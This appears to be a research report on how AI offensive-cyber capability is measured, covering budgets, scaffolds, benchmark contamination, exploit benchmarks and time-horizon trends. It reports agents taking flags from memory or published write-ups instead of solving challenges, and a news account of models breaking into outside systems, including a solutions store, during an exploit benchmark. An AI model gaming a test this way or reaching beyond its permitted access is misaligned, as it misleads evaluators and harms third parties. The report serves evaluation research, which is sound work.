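Tight budgets affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each of 78 CTF tasks with the time a human expert would take. Across these and a set of software tasks, the tokens needed grow with human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete 80% of tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million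 tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

AISI still uses the smaller budget to compare models over time. It acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, but without the cap the best models succeed so often that the current tasks can't be used to estimate their limits.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with five attempts per task. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the threshold for this was low. A model's score only had to be rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. With 355 attempts per model, two extra successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens would have been enough. The result is good evidence that scores had not completely levelled off, but it doesn't show that every model had much left to gain.

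Some studies have found little benefit from larger budgets. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a large increase in budget gave one unnamed model a negligible improvement on Cybench. The tasks that models solved were mostly from InterCode-CTF, and the vast majority of successes needed fewer than 2.5 million tokens. These findings are compatible with AISI's, because extra tokens don't help on a task that a model solves quickly, or on one where it gets stuck and repeats itself. AISI says that until about November 2025 many models plateaued early, and that newer ones make better use of a large budget.

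*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents that used more tokens did not succeed more often, possibly because harder problems take more tokens. A higher token budget can still raise a model's score, even if its longest runs usually fail.

Evaluators can also change how much a model reasons before each action. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5's score on a 300-task sample of CyberGym from 7.7% to 22.0% by switching from minimal to high reasoning effort while keeping the 100-step limit. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model built for security work, argues that a Cybench score with no stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". This is a fair description of GPT-5 on CyberGym, though it exaggerates the effect of budget for a model that can solve nearly every task within a small budget.

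### Money as a budget

Token prices differ between models, so a dollar limit gives a different comparison from a token limit. *Beyond Success Rate* gave most models up to $2.10 per attempt on 39 Cybench challenges, with three attempts at each. It then used the records of those attempts to count only the successes that had cost $0.80 or less.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
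|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

The cheaper DeepSeek v4 Flash outscored Opus 4.8 at both limits by working longer, averaging 145 tool calls per attempt against 24 for Opus 4.8. A token limit would have favoured it less.

Irregular has proposed another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. *Beyond Success Rate* reports similar figures of $1.16 for GPT-5.5, $1.45 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and $3.18 for Opus 4.8. But it seems to divide the cost of all 117 attempts by the average number of challenges solved in one round of 39, which triples the result. Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 is too high for a single round, since 39 attempts at $2.10 each would cost $81.90. Irregular's measure would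 give about $0.39, $0.48 and $1.06.

The last few successes cost the most. With a limit of $0.80, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 89 attempts at about 34 cents per success. Raising the limit to $2.10 produced 12 more successes for another $18.45, or about $1.54 each. AISI and Irregular expect that cost per success will generally fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success can therefore be too small to show everything a model can do.

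A single attempt with a large token budget is still cheap. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations become expensive because evaluators repeat such attempts across many tasks and models.

### What a scaffold contributes

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, from Palisade Research, reports that its best agent solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks, or 95%, with up to five attempts per task. Google DeepMind had earlier reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0. EnIGMA, a 2024 agent with added tools for operating a debugger and keeping a server connection open, had solved 72 of 100.

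Several things differ at once in these comparisons. Palisade had removed 15 tasks, most because they needed unavailable internet resources. If EnIGMA failed all 15, its score on the remaining 85 was 85%, and the gap between the two agents is 10 points rather than 23. Palisade's agent also had no interactive tools like EnIGMA's, so such tools weren't necessary for these high-school-level tasks, though they may matter more on harder ones.

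Palisade's results for GPT-4o are better evidence of what a scaffold contributes, because the model stays the same. In a scaffold based on the original InterCode design, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks with ten attempts at each. It solved 78 with five attempts at each in Palisade's scaffold, without the planning step that used a stronger model. Palisade's scaffold had the model write out its reasoning before each action, provided more software tools, and allowed 30 turns instead of 10.

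The researchers also changed one part of the full agent at a time. The full agent solved 81 tasks. It solved two to eight fewer after each change to the scaffold, and ten fewer when GPT-4o was replaced with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The smaller drops could be due to chance, and the parts probably overlap, since an agent without one of them can often use the others instead.

A different scaffold doesn't always change the overall score. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four scaffolds, two made for general programming and two for CTF challenges, including EnIGMA. At an average cost of about $2 per task, all four had similar success rates. But they solved different tasks, and together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. Four attempts with a single scaffold would also have solved more tasks than one attempt, so differences between the scaffolds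 don't explain all of the gain.

Scaffolds also affect scores on programming tests. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) compares three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 43.6%, 45.8% and 52.7%, the highest with the scaffold that the paper introduces. The more capable Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.0% in Anthropic's own scaffold. Comparing cyber and coding scores can therefore be misleading if the scaffold suits one test better than the other.

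The effects of the model and the scaffold interact. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which studies agents that try to reproduce published research, found that one model used noticeably different methods in different scaffolds. A stronger model may also need less help from the scaffold. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 could attack one simulated network only with a toolkit that handled the technical details, while Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in some trials with just a command line.

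The computers that run the test can also affect the score. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates on agent tests vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when demand is high, though it hasn't measured the size of the effect.

### Whether a score is a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get the best performance from a model. More elicitation often raises scores, so many researchers treat any score as a lower bound on ability. An agent that solves a task without cheating shows that the model can solve it in at least one set-up, but a failure may result from a lack of ability, too small a budget or a poor scaffold.

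Several scores have clearly understated what the models could do. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* cites Project Naptime, in which Google researchers redesigned the agent for one of Meta's security benchmarks. Scores rose from 5% to 100% on one type of memory flaw and from 24% to 76% on another. On CyberGym, OpenAI's o4-mini solved under 3% of tasks, partly because it often stopped to ask for confirmation when no user was there.

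Refusals can make a success rate understate a model's skill even more. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% at first, with 106 refusals, and 87.2% after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. The researchers note that other things may have changed between the two runs, but the 9.4% was clearly a poor measure of the model's skill.

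The lower-bound argument applies only to the kind of task in the test, and a lucky run can put a measured score above the model's true success rate. More seriously, a lower bound on what a model can do may be far above what an ordinary attacker would achieve with it. *CT0* describes the best results from many attempts with extended reasoning as "legitimate upper bounds for risk governance". This is compatible with the lower-bound reading, because a score with a 50-million-token budget can be lower than the model's best possible performance but higher than what most users would get.

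Evaluators also provide help that an attacker might not have. In AISI's CTF runs, the software shows the agent whether it has solved the task, and each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the target, so earlier failures don't make later attempts harder. McFadyen and colleagues found that scoring only an agent's first or last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use, lowered success rates on most of their non-cyber benchmarks. They recommend reporting scores across a range of computing budgets, because scores at small budgets help show what attackers with few resources could do.

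Computing cost is the weakest part of the objection. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely face a limit of $2 per attempt, and almost anyone can afford $45 for thirty attempts. Attackers are more plausibly held back by lacking the skill to build a scaffold or access to a model that doesn't refuse. But refusals offer little protection when another capable model will comply. DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none of its 117 attempts on Cybench and succeeded in 86% of them, at less than 50 cents per success.

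## When a solved challenge does not show the skill

Evaluators usually treat a correct flag as proof that the agent has the skill a challenge tests. That holds if the agent found the flaw, exploited it and read the flag as a result. But an agent can remember the flag from training, guess it, reach it by an unintended shortcut or copy it from a published solution. Such solves inflate scores, while tight budgets and refusals lower them.

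### Memory, write-ups and shortcuts

Contamination is the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. CTF benchmarks are prone to it because most reuse challenges from public competitions, and organisers and players often publish write-ups of the solutions. A model trained on these write-ups might remember the flag or the steps that lead to it. If it remembers only the general technique, that is ordinary expertise, which human players rely on too.

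*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* describes a clear case of an agent recalling a flag from memory. In an InterCode-CTF challenge, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download a program that would reveal the flag. Every download failed because the agent couldn't reach the host, so it never ran the program. It then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag.

An agent with internet access can look up a solution it hasn't memorised. On a Cybench web challenge, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target site, so it found the organisers' write-up in a public code repository and took the flag from there. Both tasks were broken, so no agent could have solved them as intended, and the correct score was zero.

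The same paper cites CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark that runs agents on live competitions, before anyone has published solutions. Agents scored 6.3% on the live challenges and 14.4% on the old ones in NYU CTF Bench. Some of that gap may come from the live challenges being harder, rather than from agents having memorized solutions to the old ones. CTFusion also reports that web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and that several of the submitted flags came from public solutions. The rest of the gain could be legitimate, since people also look things up during a contest.

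Shortcuts vary in how much skill they take. Sometimes the person who packages a challenge leaves the flag where the agent can read it, so solving the challenge shows almost no skill. In other cases the agent exploits a different, easier flaw in the same system. That takes skill and would also work for a real attacker, but it doesn't show that the agent can exploit the kind of flaw named in the task.

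### How six models obtained 1,056 flags

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examines the full record of each run to find out how common these routes are. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, attempted 240 challenges from four benchmarks: Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a set from Hack The Box, and the small collection CTFTiny. Each attempt could cost up to $3. Of the 1,435 runs, 47 were unusable and were excluded. The agent obtained the flag in 1,056 of the rest.

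Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in separate runs, then judged every attempt. They looked for the first step that exploited the target, and software located where the flag first appeared. If the exploit came before the flag, the run counted as a genuine solve. If the flag came from the target with no exploit before it, the researchers called the run an "undemonstrated exploit". Flags from outside sources counted as looked up. When a flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, a person decided whether the model had worked it out, remembered it or guessed it.

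The published shares and counts, using the Claude judge, give this breakdown:

| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited the target, then saw the flag | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read it from the target with no visible exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked by the test set-up, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

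The paper's main result is that only 72.9% of the flags followed an exploit that the agent carried out. This strict standard excludes the 115 flags that models worked out by reasoning. An agent that reads an encryption program and correctly calculates the hidden message without running a command has still shown the skill. If those flags count, about 84% of all flags were legitimate. The strict standard lowers each model's success rate by 17 to 23 percentage points, but counting the worked-out flags reduces the average loss to about 12 points.

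Exposed flags were nearly nine times as common as remembered or looked-up ones. The 17 cases of contamination are a minimum, though, because a model that remembers the steps of a solution and carries them out leaves a record that looks just like a genuine solve. The method can't show how many of the 770 apparently genuine solves also depended on memory. Guessing seems negligible, with one case in 1,056.

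The classification is fairly reliable. Security researchers who re-judged a sample of 92 runs, without seeing the original verdicts, agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" verdicts and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" verdicts. Some disagreement is unavoidable on very easy challenges, where reading a file may be the whole intended solution.

The share of flags that followed a visible exploit ranged from 62% to 87% across the four benchmarks. Cybench had the most doubtful solves, with 31.0% of its flags supported by neither an exploit nor a derivation. These included the flag for Robust CBC, a challenge that took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. All six models obtained this flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was exposed. A leaderboard that ranks models by their hardest solved task would have listed all six as having solved a 25-hour problem. The 2024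 models failed this task even with hints, so the exposure may be specific to the copy of Cybench in this study.

The low scores also suggest that this copy of Cybench was unusual. The typical model obtained only 36% of the flags, although GPT-5.5 had solved 94% of nearly the same set in *Beyond Success Rate* with a smaller budget. Unreachable targets, like the one in the web challenge, would explain both the low scores and some of the shortcuts. The 31.0% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to other laboratories' Cybench results.

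Deleting a few bad challenges would not solve the problem, because only five exposed their flags to every model. On 40.3% of the challenges that at least one model solved, some solves followed a visible exploit and others didn't. A simple keyword search can't reliably separate the two kinds of solve either. When the researchers tried one on the command that first produced the flag, it marked 29.0% of the unsupported solves as suspicious, but also 28.2% of the genuine ones. To tell them apart, a person or another model has to follow each run from start to finish.

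### Rewriting challenges without changing their meaning

Another way to test for shallow success is to change how a challenge looks. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing what the code does, so the same solution still works. The tool can rename variables and functions, insert loops, conditions or functions that have no effect, and add irrelevant comments. It can also make the code hard to read with an obfuscator, which encrypts the text inside the code and compresses the result.

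The tool combines these changes to turn one challenge into a family of 24 versions, including the original. The researchers made families from 16 challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. They tested nine models, four of them also at a high reasoning setting, and ran each version five times per configuration, for a total of almost 25,000 runs.

| Change to the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
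| Conditions with no effect | 95.1% |
| Functions with no effect | 94.3% |
| Loops with no effect | 88.5% |
| All of these, plus comments | 64.0% |
| All of these, plus comments and new names | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation alone | 28.4% |

Renaming alone had even less effect than inserting conditions, leaving the success rate above 96%, so models were not relying on familiar names or on the exact text of a file. The low scores after obfuscation are also evidence that models had not memorised the flags. The rewritten programs behave as before, so the flags presumably stay the same, and a model that remembered them could have submitted them despite the changes to the code.

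The larger drops could have happened even if the original successes reflected real skill, because obfuscated code takes more work to understand and each run was limited to 200,000 tokens. Honarvar and colleagues found that models made many more tool calls on the heavily altered versions and sometimes wrote programs to undo part of the obfuscation. Undoing obfuscation is an extra task, which a model may fail because it lacks the skill or runs out of tokens.

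The method also cannot detect when a model remembers a solution from a write-up, because every version in a family has the same solution and the model can apply it to all of them. The challenges were also easy, because the researchers kept only those that strong models of 2025 could already solve reliably. Only two of Cybench's 18 challenges with Python solutions passed that filter, and one of the InterCode tasks only requires running a file. The results are good evidence that models understand simple challenges, but they provide little evidence about hard ones.

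### Cybench reaches its ceiling

Even if every solve is genuine, a saturated test can't distinguish the best models. Anthropic judged Cybench saturated in early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported an average single-attempt success rate of 93% on 37 of the 40 tasks, up from 79% for Claude Opus 4.5. With 30 attempts at each task, Opus 4.6 solved all 37.

The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved all 35 tasks on each of ten attempts. In its system card, Anthropic also revised its earlier scores after finding that its software had marked some correct answers wrong. *Section 3*, a web page that reproduces the card's charts as text, gives the corrected scores as 100% for Opus 4.6, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 had gained seven points and Opus 4.5 ten, although neither model had changed, so errors in the test can be as large as the differences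 between models near the top of the scale. Dropping two tasks may account for a little of the increase.

Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench, but Anthropic did not treat this as a sign that the model could break into anything. It concluded that the benchmark is "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities" and said it might stop reporting CTF results. The model's system card also reports that it failed to complete a simulated industrial network and found no new exploit against a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

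Models with perfect scores can also differ widely in skill. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview score the same on Cybench, but on CyberGym, which uses real software, Mythos Preview scores 83% and Opus 4.6 scores 67%. On ExploitGym, a harder test that also uses real software, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 15.

### Tests on real software

Developers have since moved to tests like these. OpenAI has retired its internal CTF suite because it was saturated, and Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists ExploitBench and ExploitGym among its cyber tests. The new benchmarks mostly use known flaws in real programs. Depending on the benchmark, the agent's task ranges from showing that a flaw exists to using it to take control of the system.

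CyberGym requires the least of the agent. The agent gets the source code of an open-source project and a description of a known flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw, usually by making the program crash. The benchmark includes 1,507 flaws from 188 projects.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes BountyBench as a set of 40 web application flaws that had earned bounties, which are payments for reporting security problems. BountyBench covers more of the process by testing detection, exploitation and patching as separate pass-or-fail tasks. An agent that can patch a flaw from a clear description may be unable to find or exploit it, and separate scores show this.

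*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym stops. The agent gets an input that already triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. To succeed, the agent must run code with privileges it shouldn't have and use them to read a flag. The 898 tasks come from ordinary programs, from V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) and from the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system.

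The environment generates a new flag, so a model can't know it from training. But the researchers don't accept the flag alone as proof. A second agent reads the record of the run and rejects the solve if it used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. The score therefore includes a check like the one in the provenance study.

In the main experiment, agents had two hours per task and the standard defences were off.

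| Model | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) | Total (of 898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Enabling the defences substantially reduced success, but not to zero. Opus 4.7 averaged only 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for the older Opus 4.6, so its low score may be partly due to stopping early.

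Most of ExploitGym's ordinary-program tasks come from CyberGym's collection, so the two results are worth comparing. Opus 4.6 triggered 67% of CyberGym's flaws but exploited only 2% of the ordinary-program flaws in ExploitGym. Mythos Preview triggered 83% and exploited 21%. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and the time limits differ, but the gap is far too large to treat success at triggering flaws as a measure of the ability to exploit them.

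Lee and Brumley object that a pass-or-fail result doesn't show where an agent got stuck. Their benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 known V8 flaws and gives partial credit for 16 steps grouped into five tiers. The agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control inside V8's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain the damage), read and write memory outside it, and finally run code of its own choosing. It gets the patch that fixed the flaw, so it knows where to look. Fixed programs, not a language model, check every step, many of them with values randomized for each run.

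In May 2026, the publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but they almost never got further than limited control inside the sandbox. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, ran its own code. It did so on a single flaw and needed OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws within 300 turns.

An agent can't easily fake gaining control in ExploitBench, but the final step doesn't establish which flaw the agent used. ExploitGym's judge assesses that, but it may sometimes be wrong.

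Tests on real software can also be narrower than they look. Anthropic tested its models on 50 groups of crashes in Firefox 147, with five attempts per group, or 250 in total. Almost every successful attempt by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, whichever group it started from, so the 250 attempts mostly measured the same two exploits repeatedly. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did best, and it exploited four different flaws across the two versions of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher without them, perhaps because it stopped spending effort on flaws it could recognise as promising but not exploit.

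Published solutions remain a problem. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into outside systems while attempting ExploitGym in July 2026, including a store of solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym. OpenAI later used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the agent offline throughout each run.

### GPT-6 Astra on old and new flaws

ExploitBench took four months to saturate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 100%, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that it did so even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI suspected that the model's knowledge of old flaws had inflated the score, so it built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

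| Test | Material | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 older V8 flaws | 100.0% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 20 recent V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 262 files from private programs | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets, nearly all with unpublished flaws | 45.5% | 4.5% |

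The system card gives direct evidence that memory contributed to the 100%. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was working on, then recalled a different V8 flaw and used it to run its own code, which is enough for full credit under OpenAI's scoring. An old copy of V8 contains many flaws that people later discovered and published, so one well-remembered exploit might work on several tasks. A recent copy has far fewer such flaws.

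The new version is probably harder as well. It includes official releases of Chrome, whereas the original uses V8 outside the full browser. OpenAI also warns that some of the recent flaws may not let an attacker run code under the test's conditions, so the highest possible score could be below 100%. The 300-turn limit also affected scores, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 11.5% instead of 5.5% when fewer of its runs hit such limits.

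The third difference is in scoring. On the original version, OpenAI gives Astra five attempts at each flaw and combines the best results, so a score of 100% means that Astra ran its own code at least once on every task, not that it succeeded on every attempt. The 39.0% on the 20 recent flaws is most likely an average over repeated attempts, since 39.0%, 5.5% and 11.5% all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 200. It can't be the share of flaws solved at least once, because that would be a multiple of 5%.

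If so, the two scores differ by more than the underlying performance does. With an average success rate of 39% per attempt, the expected share of flaws solved at least once in five attempts is between 39% and 92%. It would be 39% if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and always failed on the others, and 92% if it had the same chance of success on every flaw. Scoring could therefore account for much of the 61-point gap, but probably not all of it.

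GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell steeply too, but the drop doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty, because its training data probably also included many of the older flaws. Its 78.5% on the older version includes partial credit for intermediate steps, which the newer version doesn't seem to give. OpenAI's two versions differ in too many ways to measure the effect of memory. A better comparison would use the same browser set-up and scoring rule for flaws published just before and just after a model's training data ended.

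However, memory can't explain Astra's lead over Sol. Astra also leads on the recent flaws, even against Sol's higher figure of 11.5%, and on Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws were unknown to the public. It leads again on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a finished program does. The SRE-Bench programs are private, so the solutions should not be in any training data, although the 262 files come from only 19 programs and are not independent tests.

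OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. It found several unknown flaws and had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to that release.

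## Time horizons: cyber ability expressed in hours of expert work

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert three hours. This is easier to interpret than a success rate of 60% on a test, which means little to someone who doesn't know the test. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure for software tasks in March 2025, and other researchers soon applied it to hacking.

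The hours measure how long a task takes a human expert, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can run for three hours unattended.

### The usual model

To estimate a horizon, evaluators need a human time for each task and a record of the model's successes and failures. They then fit a curve. The chance that the model succeeds at a task of expert length t is

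1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by β. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

Here is an invented model with h = 180 minutes and β = 0.6:

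| Expert time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 77% |
| 90 minutes | 65% |
| 3 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 35% |
| 12 hours | 23% |

If a model has a 50% horizon of 180 minutes and its log-odds of success rise by 0.6 each time the task's length halves, its 80% horizon is about 36 minutes. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The log-odds are zero at 180 minutes, so reaching 1.39 takes 1.39/0.6, or about 2.31, halvings, and 180/2^2.31 is about 36. For any success rate q, the horizon is h × 2^(−ln(q/(1−q))/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the rise in log-odds per halving.

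Evaluators choose the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. They estimate the error with a bootstrap, repeating the fit many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts to see how much the horizon varies.

The curve averages over tasks, and on most individual tasks a model tends to succeed every time or fail every time. METR looked at GPT-5, whose software horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that repeated attempts at the same task all ended the same way 83% of the time. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts were independent and their chance of success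 depended only on the task's length. A 50% horizon therefore reflects the share of tasks a model can do more than its chance of success on any one of them.

### Why 50% and 80% horizons are not interchangeable

The invented model has a 50% horizon of three hours and an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, a fivefold difference. This ratio depends on the slope, β, so there is no fixed conversion between the two horizons. With β = 1.2 instead of 0.6, the same three-hour model would have an 80% horizon of 81 minutes.

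The higher threshold matters more for work with many steps. If an attack needs ten independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 11% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a model that succeeds at each step 50% of the time.

The 50% and 80% horizons are also less independent than they look, because both come from a fitted curve with only two parameters. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on software tasks. When METR changed the model's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The model's occasional failures on these short tasks had made the curve shallower, so it dropped below 80% at shorter task lengths and reached 50%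 at longer ones.

METR also found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each model. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so models would rank in the same order on both horizons, and both would double at the same rate.

### AISI's estimates

AISI reports 80% horizons on its own suite of narrow cyber tasks, each a self-contained test of one skill. It measures each task's length in expert hours, partly timed and partly estimated, and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

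AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models of their time and reports its doubling time. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both the 50% and the 80% level. By February 2026 its estimate for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, appeared. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold for one that doubles every 8 months.

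Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. AISI said in May 2026 that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The fit includes so few models that one unusual model could in principle produce the whole result, but AISI found that leaving out any single model moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check doesn't cover errors in the tasks or their human times, which affect every model in the fit.

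The token cap probably makes the trend look slower than it is, because the newest models make better use of large token budgets, so the cap limits them more than it limits older models.

### Lyptus Research's estimates

The other main study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, mid-2025), grew out of a personal project and applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. A few months later, in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters listed the study's weaknesses: each model made only one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks were CTF challenges. The planned follow-up would add known flaws in real software, repeat each attempt and pay a security professional to estimate the times.

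Peters later founded Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which published the larger study in 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study covered 291 tasks and drew on the work of ten security professionals. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the best models of early 2026, had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The longer trend starts with GPT-2, whose horizon was 30 seconds. Going from 30 seconds to three hours in seven years takes about 8.5 doublings, or roughly one every ten months.

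Lyptus also gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, and the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a gain that large would take about ten months. The result shows that the researchers had underestimated this model's capability. They take it as a sign that they are also underestimating the rate of progress, but that would be true only if newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI found this pattern on its own tasks.

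### Why the two studies' numbers differ

Different success levels can account for most of the difference in hours between two horizons. AISI's 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an 80% horizon, while Lyptus's three hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months later, is a 50% horizon. The second figure is about eleven times the first. If both models had the slope of the invented example, the change of threshold would account for a factor of five, leaving growth of about 2.3-fold, or a little over one doubling. The true slopes may be different, so this only shows how large the error from comparing the two figures directly could be.

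The period covered matters more to the difference in doubling times than the success level. Lyptus's 9.8 months includes the slow years before 2024, so its 5.7-month figure is the better comparison with AISI's 4.7 months. These imply yearly growth of 4.3-fold and 5.9-fold. The success level can't easily explain the difference, since the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate as long as the slope stays the same. The studies also used different tasks, models and human times, and each fit includes few leading models, so a one-month gap is weak evidence of a real disagreement.

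The level of a horizon is much less stable than its trend, as the two studies by Peters and Lyptus illustrate. The best model's horizon was six minutes in the first study, in mid-2025, and three hours in the second, in early 2026. That is a 30-fold rise in about eight months, whereas doubling every five months would have produced only a threefold rise. Lyptus's trend since 2024 implies a horizon of roughly an hour for the best models of mid-2025, so most of the 30-fold rise probably came from changes in the tasks and the human completion times. Peters had already acknowledged that the human times behind the first study's CTF estimates could be a significant reason why its horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

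The doubling time hardly changed between the two studies. If every human completion time is too short by the same factor, every horizon shrinks by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same.

### How good the human times are

Human completion times are noisy even when researchers measure them carefully. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts at its software tasks fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. AISI relies on estimates for more than half of its tasks, so if estimates are equally rough in security, many of its task lengths could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

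Errors in the recorded task times inflate the 50% horizons of the best models, because the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be too long. One correction that METR tried would lower those horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. The same correction would raise the 80% horizons by about 20%.

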